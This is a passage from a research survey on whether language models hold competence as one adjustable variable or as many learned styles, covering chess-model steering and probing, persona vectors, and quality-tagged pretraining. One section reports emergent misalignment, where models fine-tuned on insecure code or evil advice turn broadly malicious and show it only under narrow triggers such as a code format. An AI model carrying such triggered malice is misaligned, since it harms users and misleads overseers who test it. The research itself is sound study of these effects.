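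The models then played Stockfish at its weakest setting, which Karvonen puts at about 1300 Elo. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. Each figure is a percentage score over 5,000 games, with draws counting as half:

| Model and start | No steering | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
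| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

By the Elo formula, adding the vector raised the 16-layer model's rating by about 23 points in games from the normal starting position, and subtracting it lowered the rating by about 490. In games that began with random moves, adding it raised the rating by about 230.

The large loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost any disturbance to a network's internal state can make it play worse. The high share of legal moves rules out a complete breakdown, but not more general damage. An improvement is harder to produce by accident. The 2.7-point gain from the normal start is about three times its standard error, but the true gain is probably smaller, because Karvonen tried several combinations of layers and strengths and reported the best. The gains after random moves are far too large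 for this selection to explain.

The pattern resembles the results with personas, where novice prompts sometimes lowered scores a lot and expert prompts rarely raised them. Karvonen attributes it to the training data, whose players had an average rating of 1,690, higher than the model's own level. The model would then already be trying to predict better moves than it can work out, so a higher estimate of the players' skill would add little. The comparison between the two ratings is loose because the 1,690 comes from Lichess, while the model's level comes from games against an engine rated on a different scale. Litman (2026) also notes in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that online ratings run well above US Chess Federation ratings.

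### Why random moves lead to weak play

After 20 random moves, the 16-layer model's score fell from 69.6 to 16.7 percent. Karvonen's explanation is that skilled players don't make random moves, so a good predictor should expect the rest of the game to be weak too. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, his less technical account of the work, he compares this to GPT-3 answering nonsense questions with more nonsense. GPT-3 could object to such questions if the prompt invited it to, so its answers didn't show that it couldn't recognize them as nonsense.

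Karvonen checked this by applying his skill probe to 4,000 games with random starts, and it classified 99.4 percent of them as low-skill. This is consistent with his explanation but doesn't add much support, because the probe has only two possible outputs and random moves look more like a weak player's than a strong one's.

Steering provides better evidence. Adding the skill vector recovered 26.5 of the 53 points lost after the random moves. The vector came from ordinary games, and adding the same few hundred numbers to a layer at every step can't teach a network chess, so the model must already have been able to play better in these positions than it did. It also wasn't simply continuing the random moves, since a player moving at random would almost never beat even a weak engine. The training data contained only human games, so the closest match for a random opening was probably a weak human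 player.

Karvonen played Stockfish settings against each other and found no sign that random moves even out the odds between two players, as a reader of the earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, had suggested. In one pair, the stronger setting scored 81.2 percent both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. In another, it scored 65.5 percent from the normal start and 72.8 percent after random moves. Evening out the odds also can't explain why the model's score fell as far as 16.7 percent, because it would have moved the score towards 50 percent.

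A more serious alternative is that the model may understand these positions less well, because twenty random moves produce positions that human players almost never reach. Karvonen didn't report whether his probes could still read the piece positions accurately in these games. He leaves open whether the model failed to regain the other half of its lost score because it plays worse in strange positions or because the vector is a crude tool.

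The vector may also capture differences other than skill, because by turn 25 strong and weak players' games probably differ in their openings and in how many pieces are left, and the subtraction would keep those differences. Karvonen compared steering with no steering, but a stricter test would also try a placebo direction of the same size. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* did this in a much larger chess transformer, for pins, where a piece can't legally move because that would expose its king. Steering along the pin direction changed how the network evaluated positions, but two controls, including a placebo direction for a broader concept, raised doubts about what the change meant.

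A cleaner experiment would keep the position the same and change only the moves that led to it. For example, each side could take two moves to put a bishop on a square it could have reached in one. The position and the player to move would be the same, but the record would look clumsier. If the model then played worse, the position couldn't be the reason. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes chess language models in general as adapting to the quality of the moves they have seen, with weak moves leading to weaker continuations. But Karvonen's random starts changed both the quality of the moves and the position.

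### Stating the rating

A prompt can also state how strong the players are. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested this with a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. Changing the Elo rating in the prompt barely changed the quality of the model's moves. The paper suggests that a model learns an average style of play if it doesn't use the rating. Naming an expert in a prompt also has a small effect, which could be because the assistant persona is already performing at its best, but there is no such persona here. The model may never have learned how the rating should affect its moves.

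Training can teach a chess model to connect the rating in a prompt with strength of play. For *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) froze the weights of a strong chess network and added a text model based on ChessGPT to adjust its moves. They trained the added parts on human games paired with written prompts, many of which gave the players' ratings. The probabilities of the most likely moves then shifted fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt changed, though small changes in wording could still noticeably change the moves. For ratings far below any in the training data, the system drifted back towards stronger play, which Siu and Istead attributed to the frozen network.

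The Maia models don't use text and take the rating as a separate input. They learn to predict the move that a person of a given strength would make, including that person's mistakes. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network, Maia-2, on 169 million games. It takes as input the current position and both players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands. Earlier moves aren't included, so the ratings are its only evidence of skill apart from the position itself.

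With the position fixed, changing the player's rating changed Maia-2's predicted move up to 22 percent of the time, and changing the opponent's rating changed it up to 6 percent of the time. In about 22 percent of positions, the model predicted a worse move at low ratings, then switched to the best move at some higher rating and stayed with it. Researchers can use these positions to compare the same network on the same problem with the rating set low enough for it to fail and high enough for it to succeed.

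### Knowledge held and knowledge used

A low rating could make Maia-2 play badly in two ways. The network might stop representing important facts about the position, such as a threat to its queen, or it might still represent the threat but choose a move that ignores it. Jiao and colleagues tested these possibilities on 1.15 million positions where Maia-2 chose the best move at high ratings but blundered at the lowest one. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

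The researchers wrote rules to check each position for 172 simple concepts. Most of these concern single squares, such as whether the opponent attacks a piece on e4 more times than its own side defends it. Others cover forks, pins, bishop pairs and dangers to the king or queen. They trained a linear probe for each concept in each rating band, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would score 50 percent. The probes averaged about 96 percent, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by only 0.57 points across the bands. Probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93 percent at the lowest. The concepts therefore remain detectable when the rating drops, and are encoded in nearly the same form.

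Some of this stability comes from Maia-2's architecture. The first part of the network processes the board without the rating, which enters only in the two attention blocks that follow. A low rating therefore can't make the early part lose a fact, so the probes could only have detected a loss caused by the rating in the later blocks.

The concepts are also plain facts that a program can check without looking ahead. When Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 in 2024, they could read simple facts, such as whether a player had two bishops, from the network equally well at every rating. But they could read Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more easily at high ratings. Judging who stands better is a large part of chess skill, so a low rating does seem to weaken some of what the network represents.

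Jiao and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal state at a low rating contained enough information to find the best move. They froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final state into a score for each move, and retrained that layer to choose the best move. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In a different experiment, they left the weights alone and amplified internal features linked to the concept. They found these features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks an internal state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The table gives the percentage of test positions where Maia-2 chose the best move:

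| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The result for the retrained layer suggests that a low rating changes how the network uses its knowledge rather than removing it. An output layer only computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, so it can't calculate further ahead or analyze the board again. If the low rating had erased the information that points to the best move, no choice of weights could have recovered it.

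Retraining could still have worked by fitting some quirk of the low-rating states. To check, Jiao and colleagues trained the output layers only on states from the highest rating, then used them at lower ratings. Accuracy below 1200 was still 80.0 percent, so most of the information the output layers need to find a strong player's move is encoded the same way when Maia-2 imitates a weak one.

Amplifying features recovered less, but this experiment included a control that Karvonen's lacked. Amplifying randomly chosen features raised accuracy below 1200 only from 14.4 to 16.3 percent. Amplifying the right features changed the concept probes' average accuracy by less than one point, so the better moves didn't come from making the concepts easier to detect.

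### How much of the skill was there all along

The starting accuracy of 14.4 percent is low because Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating, which makes its accuracy at that rating zero by definition. The "below 1200" row averages that setting with the next one up, which must therefore have scored about 29 percent. The selection also guarantees that Maia-2 can solve every position at its highest rating, so the data include no positions that it gets wrong at every rating, which might reveal knowledge it lacks. The recovery shows that weak settings can reach most of what the strong setting already does on these positions, but it is not evidence about play beyond that.

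Each retrained layer also had help that a chess player wouldn't get, because its training and test positions all contained the same concept and the best move always dealt with it. Deciding which feature of a position matters most is part of chess skill, and sorting the positions by concept made some of that decision in advance, as a worksheet headed "Forks" does for a student. When Jiao and colleagues used each layer on positions chosen for other concepts, it did worse on average than the original output layer at every rating from 1200 up, because it had learned to respond to one kind of threat rather than to play better in general.

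The results still support the narrower claim that setting Maia-2 to a low rating leaves many basic facts about the position represented in the network but changes which of them determine the move. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that this is the only way the rating affects the network. Because each concept needed its own output layer, the recovery doesn't show that one general adjustment turns a weak player into a strong one.

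Litman found signs that a higher rating also brings more of the network into use. He studied Maia-3, a newer family of models that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. Its largest version predicts human moves with 57.1 percent accuracy. Maia-3 represents a rating $k$ as a point on a straight line between two learned vectors, one for the weakest play and one for the strongest:

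$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers. He switched off each of its 128 attention heads in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the score of a given move changed. For knight forks that attack the king and queen together, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers as the rating rose. For forks by other pieces, it increased by a little over half a layer.

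One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and together accounted for about 30 percent of the total effect. Litman tentatively suggests that the early head does a basic calculation the model uses at every rating, such as finding pieces a fork could attack, and that the model adds more specialized calculations at higher ratings.

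The constant early head fits the idea that Maia models keep their basic knowledge at low ratings. The growing contribution of later heads fits it less well. If those heads compute something the network doesn't compute at low ratings, the weak player is missing that result, not just failing to act on it. Litman hasn't established what the heads compute. Part of the shift is also unrelated to tactics, because even blunders moved 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper as the rating rose, although the network became less likely to play them.

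### From a supplied rating to an inferred one

Maia-2 can't show how a model would estimate skill from a prompt, because the researchers give it the player's rating. Karvonen's model does estimate skill from the moves, but his experiments don't measure which chess concepts it still represents when it plays badly. A rating also leaves out useful information about a player. Tang and colleagues left earlier moves out of Maia-2's input because they expected them to have only a small effect on a player's next move. Monroe and colleagues included the seven previous positions along with the ratings, which substantially improved their predictions of human moves. The extra information may be about the player's plans as well as their skill.

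All these networks are also tiny next to a commercial language model, and they handle only chess. Jiao and colleagues warn that their results don't show that language models work the same way. A language model told to write like a novice has no rating scale to follow, and its training text covers so many subjects that "novice" could mean something different in each one. Chess positions also have a best move that an engine can usually find, while a student's essay or a half-finished program has no single best continuation.

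Researchers could combine the two lines of chess research by giving Karvonen's model two game records that reach the same position, one through careful play and one through clumsy play, and running probes for the 172 concepts after each. If the model chose a worse move after the clumsy record while the probes detected the threats equally well, it would have inferred a weaker player from the text and stopped using knowledge it still had. This experiment would be the closest chess equivalent to the programmer's two files.

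## Whether competence is one setting or many learned styles

Karvonen made a chess model play better or worse by adding or subtracting one vector, but chess needs only one kind of skill. A general language model also writes code, essays and medical advice. Suppose a programmer pastes a half-written letter to her landlord below her buggy code and has the model finish the letter. If the bugs have lowered the model's general estimate of her skill, its part of the letter should be worse than it would be without the code. If the model has only recognized the style of a sloppy code repository, the code should make little difference to the letter.

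### Three ways a model could store competence

Let $Q_d(x)$ be the average quality of what a model writes in domain $d$ after prompt $x$. A model with one general skill variable, $s$, would follow

$$Q_d(x) = f_d(s(x))$$

where each function $f_d$ rises with $s$. The functions can differ, so the same setting might give good code and mediocre poetry, but every domain uses the same $s$, and a prompt can set it anywhere on the scale.

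A model with many registers has no such scale. It has learned the style of textbooks, of beginners' forums, of corporate code and so on, and each register $r$ has its own typical quality $q_{r,d}$ in each domain. The prompt only determines the weights $w_r$, which add up to 1:

$$Q_d(x) = \sum_r w_r(x)\, q_{r,d}$$

The textbook register explains things well because the authors of textbooks do, and nothing inside the model has to represent skill.

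In a middle case, each domain has its own skill variable, so that $Q_d(x) = f_d(s_d(x))$. Programming skill and legal skill would each be adjustable, but evidence about one would be weak evidence about the other. All three cases fit the mixture formula, so distinguishing them requires testing predictions on which they differ.

A single skill variable set to a medium level and a mixture of learned styles can produce the same average pass rate, but the spread from file to file can distinguish them if the model keeps to one style within each file. Suppose the model writes a working function 90 percent of the time in a textbook style and 30 percent of the time in the style of a beginners' forum. A prompt that makes the two styles equally likely gives an average of 60 percent. In files of ten functions, a steady 60 percent rate gives five to seven working functions in two-thirds of the files.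 The mixture does so in only about one file in nine, because most of its files are clearly good or clearly bad.

| Test | One skill variable | One variable per domain | Many registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless code before a letter | Worse letter | Little or no change | Worse only if the same sources contain both |
| A prompt suggesting medium skill | Medium work in every sample | Medium work within that domain | A mix of good and bad samples, unless some register is of medium quality |
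| Irrelevant details, such as a favourite colour | No effect | No effect | An effect if they suggest a different source |
| A famous cryptographer writing about gardening | Skill carries over | Ordinary gardening advice | Depends on the most similar familiar source |
| Work better than any in the training text | Possible if the variable can go higher | Possible within a domain | Impossible, since an average can't exceed its largest term |

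The persona results favour registers, since irrelevant details could lower a model's score by almost 30 points and a higher stated level of education didn't reliably raise scores. These results don't rule out a skill variable, because a model could have one and still be sensitive to wording. Even within chess, Jiao and colleagues needed a separate output layer for each tactical concept. A model's recall of historical bugs from training fits none of the three cases, because it depends on one particular passage.

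### Truthful authors as a group

Work on truthfulness provides evidence on transfer between topics. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) try to explain why probes can tell true statements from false ones inside models trained without truth labels. They propose that truthful authors resemble each other, for instance in formality and in the facts they agree on, so a model can learn a "truthful persona" that covers the whole group, although no single author is right about everything.

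To test whether learning to answer some questions truthfully carries over to unrelated ones, researchers trained Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, on true answers to 80 percent of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The share of answers they judged truthful rose from 31.7 to 58.0 percent, even though learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help with a question about climate. Training on false answers lowered the share to 6.7 percent. Training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the increase.

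The questions do share some quirks. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many contain a false premise, so "no" is often the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful training raised the score only from 54.2 to 59.4 percent, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 30.7 percent. So outside the original benchmark, there is good evidence that untruthfulness transfers but little evidence that truthfulness does.

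Their synthetic experiment shows when a general variable should appear. They trained a small transformer on equations written by named agents. Each of the four operators had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction. In one dataset, two agents nearly always used the true meanings and a third nearly always used the false ones. In the other, each of the three was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between agents. Both datasets also contained four agents who never used the fourth operator, and the experiment tested how the model predicted they would use it.

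When truthful agents formed a group, the model predicted that a new agent who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that one who had been untruthful about the three would be untruthful about the fourth. Without the group, its predictions showed no clear pattern. It even predicted false answers from the most truthful new agent, because the most similar agent in its training data was wrong about the fourth operator.

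By the same logic, a model should learn a general skill variable only if skill in one domain tends to accompany skill in others. Individual authors probably don't show much of that pattern, since good programmers aren't usually good lawyers. Publishers might, because across subjects, textbooks and journals are fairly reliable and forums are uneven. A model could learn a broad variable for how carefully someone checked a text, but this would be hard to distinguish from two very large registers, one for checked text and one for unchecked text.

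Joshi and colleagues also trained probes on the small model's internal state just before it answered. The probes recovered the true answer 92 to 100 percent of the time and the false one 79 to 96 percent, whichever kind of agent the equation named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did far worse. The model apparently computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent, much as Maia-2 keeps most of its chess knowledge at a low rating. But the experiment made the true and false answers equally easy to compute. Expert work is usually harder to produce than poor work, so a model may switch more easily from false answers to true ones than from poor work to expert work.

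### Directions for character

Researchers have also looked for such variables directly, by computing a vector for a character trait as Karvonen did for chess skill. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the result a *persona vector* and notes that computing one requires only a plain description of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and reports that adding one can produce bad behaviour and subtracting it can suppress that behaviour. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the vectors change most in early training and keep refining after that, so models form them while learning to predict text, before they are trained as assistants.

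Anyone could compute a vector for "incompetent" in the same way, but this would prove little, because any two sets of prompts have some average difference. A more demanding test is to find the largest differences between characters in the model's states, without choosing a trait in advance.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in 275 roles. They averaged each model's internal state in each role, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the roles differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation. The largest direction was nearly the same in all three models and ran from roles similar to the default assistant, such as reviewer and consultant, to fantastical or theatrical ones, such as ghost and bard.

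None of the three largest directions looks like skill. In Qwen and Llama, "amateur" was close to "teenager" and "procrastinator" on the second direction, with "hive" and "swarm" at the opposite end. In Gemma, it was close to "chef" and "bartender", opposite "theorist" and "perfectionist", which suggests informality more than low ability. But the questions asked about attitudes, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, so the answers were unlikely to reveal differences in ability.

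Competence may instead be part of what makes a role assistant-like. In Gemma, the engineer, analyst and researcher roles are at the assistant end, and "fool" is among the roles least like the default assistant in both Gemma and Llama. Lu and colleagues also stopped Qwen and Llama from drifting too far from the assistant end, which cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent but barely changed scores on maths, general knowledge and instruction-following. So the direction isn't a simple control for skill, although the method acts only when a model drifts, which technical questions rarely cause.

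### Incompetent or malicious

A model that learns to write insecure code could infer that the author it is imitating either doesn't know any better or wants to do harm. Marks and colleagues noted that such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples, and called it *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that their model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a broader set of 48.

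*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect didn't appear in either of two controls, one with secure code and one with insecure code that the user had requested for a benign educational purpose. The educational control can't by itself show whether the model learned incompetence or malice, because the request explains the flaws without either one. Changes in the model's other behavior are better evidence. A model that had learned incompetence should get sums and facts wrong, while one that had learned malice should recommend crimes and keep its abilities.

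Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found signs that GPT-4o represents malice and error separately. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Jiao and colleagues did for chess, to find features that became more active after training on bad code or bad advice. Amplifying the most influential one, which responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less factual. Amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors, but satirists say false things on purpose, so this feature doesn't represent a lack of knowledge either.

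Nearly all of the ten strongest features correspond to kinds of text, such as sarcastic advice, fan fiction and scathing reviews, which looks like a list of styles. But Wang and colleagues selected features for their effect on misalignment, which they defined as malicious, illegal or unethical content, so they would have missed a feature for clumsy beginners.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate competence from alignment more cleanly. They trained two open models on either incorrect advice or advice from a deliberately evil assistant. Incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subject areas and produced almost no misalignment. The evil answers produced strong misalignment and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. Of the results in these studies, the drop in scores after incorrect advice comes closest to showing a model adopt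 a generally incompetent character. Extra training alone can't easily explain the drop, since training on the evil answers didn't cause one. But the models may have learned only to give wrong answers, not to imitate a less able author.

These results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that incorrect advice in eight domains made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Part of the explanation may be that models differ a great deal. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and measured eight bad behaviours. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before training and $r'$ after, the score is

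$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models scored lowest, though Qwen's result may be due to an architecture that this kind of training hardly reaches.

Domingues and colleagues also tested science knowledge, maths and instruction-following, and in six of the eight models the average score changed by no more than 1.7 points. Llama 3.3 70B lost 1.7 points while its hallucination score rose by 0.41, so it said many more false things without a matching loss of ability. Ministral lost 6.7 points and was also the most misaligned, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Together, the studies suggest that insecure code and bad advice change a model's character more than its competence, which doesn't fit a single scale from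 good to bad covering both skill and morals.

The educational control is less clean than it first seemed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data became misaligned when test questions resembled the training prompts, for example by mentioning an educational purpose. In Nadaf's experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, the educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent for versions trained on plain insecure code. The framing did have a small effect on the first step of training. In 69 percent of the question groups, that step moved the model further towards misaligned answers when the same code lacked the educational explanation.

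### General traits with narrow triggers

Emergent misalignment also bears on whether traits are general or tied to particular sources. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ordinary chat data mixed with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When told to write its answers as Python strings, as in the code data, a model trained with only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. A model with one global setting should have behaved similarly in both formats. Instead, the model tied the bad character to the format of the bad data, as the register hypothesis predicts.

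Nadaf found a much more general pattern. In each of four domains, including code, he ran the same text through a model after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference between the model's internal states gave a direction for that domain. The overlap between these directions averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. Removing the shared directions throughout training on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, though the model also failed to learn the bad advice. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent. The evidence comes from one model with 14 billion parameters.

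These findings are compatible because a model can have a general trait that affects every topic and still learn to show it only under narrow conditions. Competence might work the same way, but Nadaf compared reckless speakers with cautious ones rather than novices with experts. Repeating the experiment with the same text attributed first to a novice and then to an expert would show how much of the difference is common to law, code and medicine.

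### Directions for expertise and for correct answers

The closest search for a representation of expertise looked at the expertise of the user. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) computed a direction by subtracting a model's average state on sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" from its average on claims of long study. None of the sentences named a profession. But when a question included the user's occupation, the model's state lay further along this direction if the occupation was relevant to the question. This held for nearly all of the 20 professions tested.

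Adding the vector made answers harder to read, and subtracting it made them easier. In a separate hiring task, adding it raised the share of job candidates that Gemma 2 2B would hire from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 24.8 percent. So models seem to represent a person's expertise in a way that carries over between professions and tasks. But the measure also varied with the user's stated income, which has no bearing on expertise. Fuentes and Mueller didn't test whether the vector makes answers more correct, and a direction for the reader's expertise might not affect how well the model writes.

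Studies of correctness come closer to the middle case. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. The directions for factual reasoning, specialist knowledge and calibrated truthfulness were nearly at right angles to one another. A direction learned from factual questions worked on other factual questions but not on different types. It was only moderately accurate, with a 69 percent chance of ranking a random right answer above a random wrong one, compared with 58 percent for the model's own probabilities.

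*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) found broader transfer in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe trained on trivia could predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly, and it worked on varied sets of knowledge questions but did poorly on questions that needed mathematical reasoning. Both studies suggest several partly separate variables. But a correct answer depends on how hard the question is as well as on who is answering, so a direction for "I will get this right" may reflect the model's confidence rather than an author's skill.

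Such directions may not be adjustable either. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with 3 million parameters on puzzles that require combining six numbers to reach a target. As the model worked, probes predicted with increasing accuracy whether its final answer would be right. The researchers then built directions in three ways, including one optimized to make correct answers more likely, and added them at many points in the network. None consistently improved the model's reasoning.

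This seems to be the opposite of Karvonen's result, possibly because his model had learned to imitate both strong and weak players. Nwadike and colleagues trained theirs on solutions from a search algorithm, so it had no better and worse authors to distinguish. A direction may improve a model's work when it affects whom the model imitates, but have no effect when it only records how well the current attempt is going.

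## Training that labels quality or raises the default

Researchers can control a model's skill through training instead of searching for a direction inside a trained network. They can label each piece of training text as good or bad, then ask the model for the good kind. They can also keep training a base model until it does good work without any special request. Both methods change the weights, so the same prompt produces work of a different quality.

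### Conditional training

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested the first method, called *conditional training*. A model trained on internet text learns to imitate its insults and careless code. Deleting the bad text leaves less to learn from, so the researchers kept it and labelled it.

An automatic scorer rates each segment of the training text, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. Korbak and colleagues used a different scorer in each of their experiments. One estimated how offensive a sentence was, another counted personal details such as email addresses, and the last counted violations of PEP8, Python's style guide. A program then puts a "good" tag before each segment whose score meets a threshold and a "bad" tag before the others. A line of code got the good tag only if it broke no PEP8 rule.

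The model then trains on the tagged text in the usual way. If the segments are $x^1$ to $x^n$ and their tags are $c^1$ to $c^n$, it maximizes

$$\log \pi(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. The tags are part of the sequence, so the model learns what kind of text follows a good tag and also which tag is likely to come next. After several careless lines, it should expect a bad tag. When someone uses the model, the software starts the text with a good tag and sets the probability of a bad tag to zero, which overrides that expectation.

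The models were small, with 124 million parameters. Text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and text from the tagged model scored 0.0011, about 13 times lower. On a set of language-understanding tasks, the tagged model scored 71.4, nearly as high as the ordinary model's 72.1.

Korbak and colleagues also used another model to search for openings that elicit offensive text. The most effective opening against the ordinary model produced continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. The good tag therefore remained fairly effective against a strong cue in the prompt, though the attacks were still improving after ten rounds.

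The code experiment tests competence more directly, and its results were worse. The tag improved the style of the code, but the tagged model solved fewer HumanEval problems than the untagged one. If a single skill variable controlled both tidiness and correctness, asking for tidy code should also have made the code correct more often. Models this small solve few problems, so the evidence is weak, but it fits a model with separate registers better than one with a single general skill.

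### Why a tag is better evidence than a claim

A cue such as "written by an expert" helps only if skilled authors write it more often than unskilled ones do. The developer's scorer assigns a quality tag after checking the work, so the tag doesn't depend on what authors say about themselves.

In the earlier example, 12 percent of all functions have a bug. Suppose a scorer gives the bad tag to 95 percent of the buggy functions and, by mistake, to 5 percent of the clean ones. Out of every 100 functions, the good tag goes to 83.6 clean ones and 0.6 buggy ones, so 0.7 percent of the functions with that tag have a bug. This is lower than the careful authors' bug rate of 5 percent because the tag picks out individual functions rather than authors. Given the good tag, an ideal predictor would match the 0.7 percent, but a real model may not be able to, since it has to write code that good without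 the scorer checking it.

A tag also has a fixed meaning because only the scorer writes it, whereas the word "expert" appears in the training text in boasts, job adverts and jokes. But a tag has this meaning only for a model that saw it in training, and its usefulness depends on what the scorer measures. Training on the PEP8 tags couldn't make a model write correct programs, because the scorer didn't check correctness.

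### Labels for the source of a text

An older method labels text by its source. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on text that began with a *control code*, such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews". The code at the start of a prompt then determines the kind of text the model writes. Given "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a scream and a spider under the horror code, and a satisfied customer's review under the review code. The model can also estimate which source a passage most likely came from, which is the inference the register hypothesis depends on. Most codes mark a subject or style, though the review code can be combined with a star rating.

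Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the address of each document's source website in front of the document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent. With no address in the prompt, their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 percent on ten tasks, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained without addresses, which needed 50 percent more training text to catch up.

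They then made up a suitable address for each task, such as that of an imaginary trivia site for science questions. This raised the average of the model trained with addresses from 56.7 to 57.2 percent, and that of the ordinary model only from 55.7 to 55.8. The half-point gain may partly be luck, since each task had about 1,000 questions. A test with no worked examples in the prompt, run only on the model trained with addresses, showed larger effects:

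| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, an anonymous forum | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

On average, the trivia site's address raised scores by 3.5 points and the forum's lowered them by 1.7. Chatbot personas often show the reverse, lowering scores more than they raise them. A base model has more room to improve if it treats a prompt without an address as the work of an average internet author. But the trivia address may help mainly by signaling that the answers should be short, as in a quiz, since the gain was much smaller when worked examples already showed the format.

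Gao and colleagues found that web addresses help training even when replaced with meaningless codes, and concluded that the addresses work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. Such grouping can help a lot when most of the text is poor. In an experiment on artificial data in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven-eighths of the training text was junk, and putting a special token in front of each useful document greatly increased the useful knowledge the model stored.

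A model can also come to depend on labels. When Gao and colleagues used addresses throughout training and then tested the model without one, it scored 28.8 percent on ARC-Challenge, compared with 42.7 percent for the ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that labels in training improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on tasks with short ones, because the models became worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a small amount of it. The author's skill is one such property, and a model that always gets a label benefits less from learning to estimate it from the text.

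### Labels for quality

Labels that grade the quality of a document have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, scored web pages for educational value and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the labelled pages. It averaged 46.6 percent on nine tasks without a label in the prompt and 47.0 percent with "Quality Score: 5", while a model trained without labels averaged 46.7 percent. Labelling pages with their source addresses did speed up training, but Fan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the gains that Gao and colleagues report from leaving the addresses out at the end of training.

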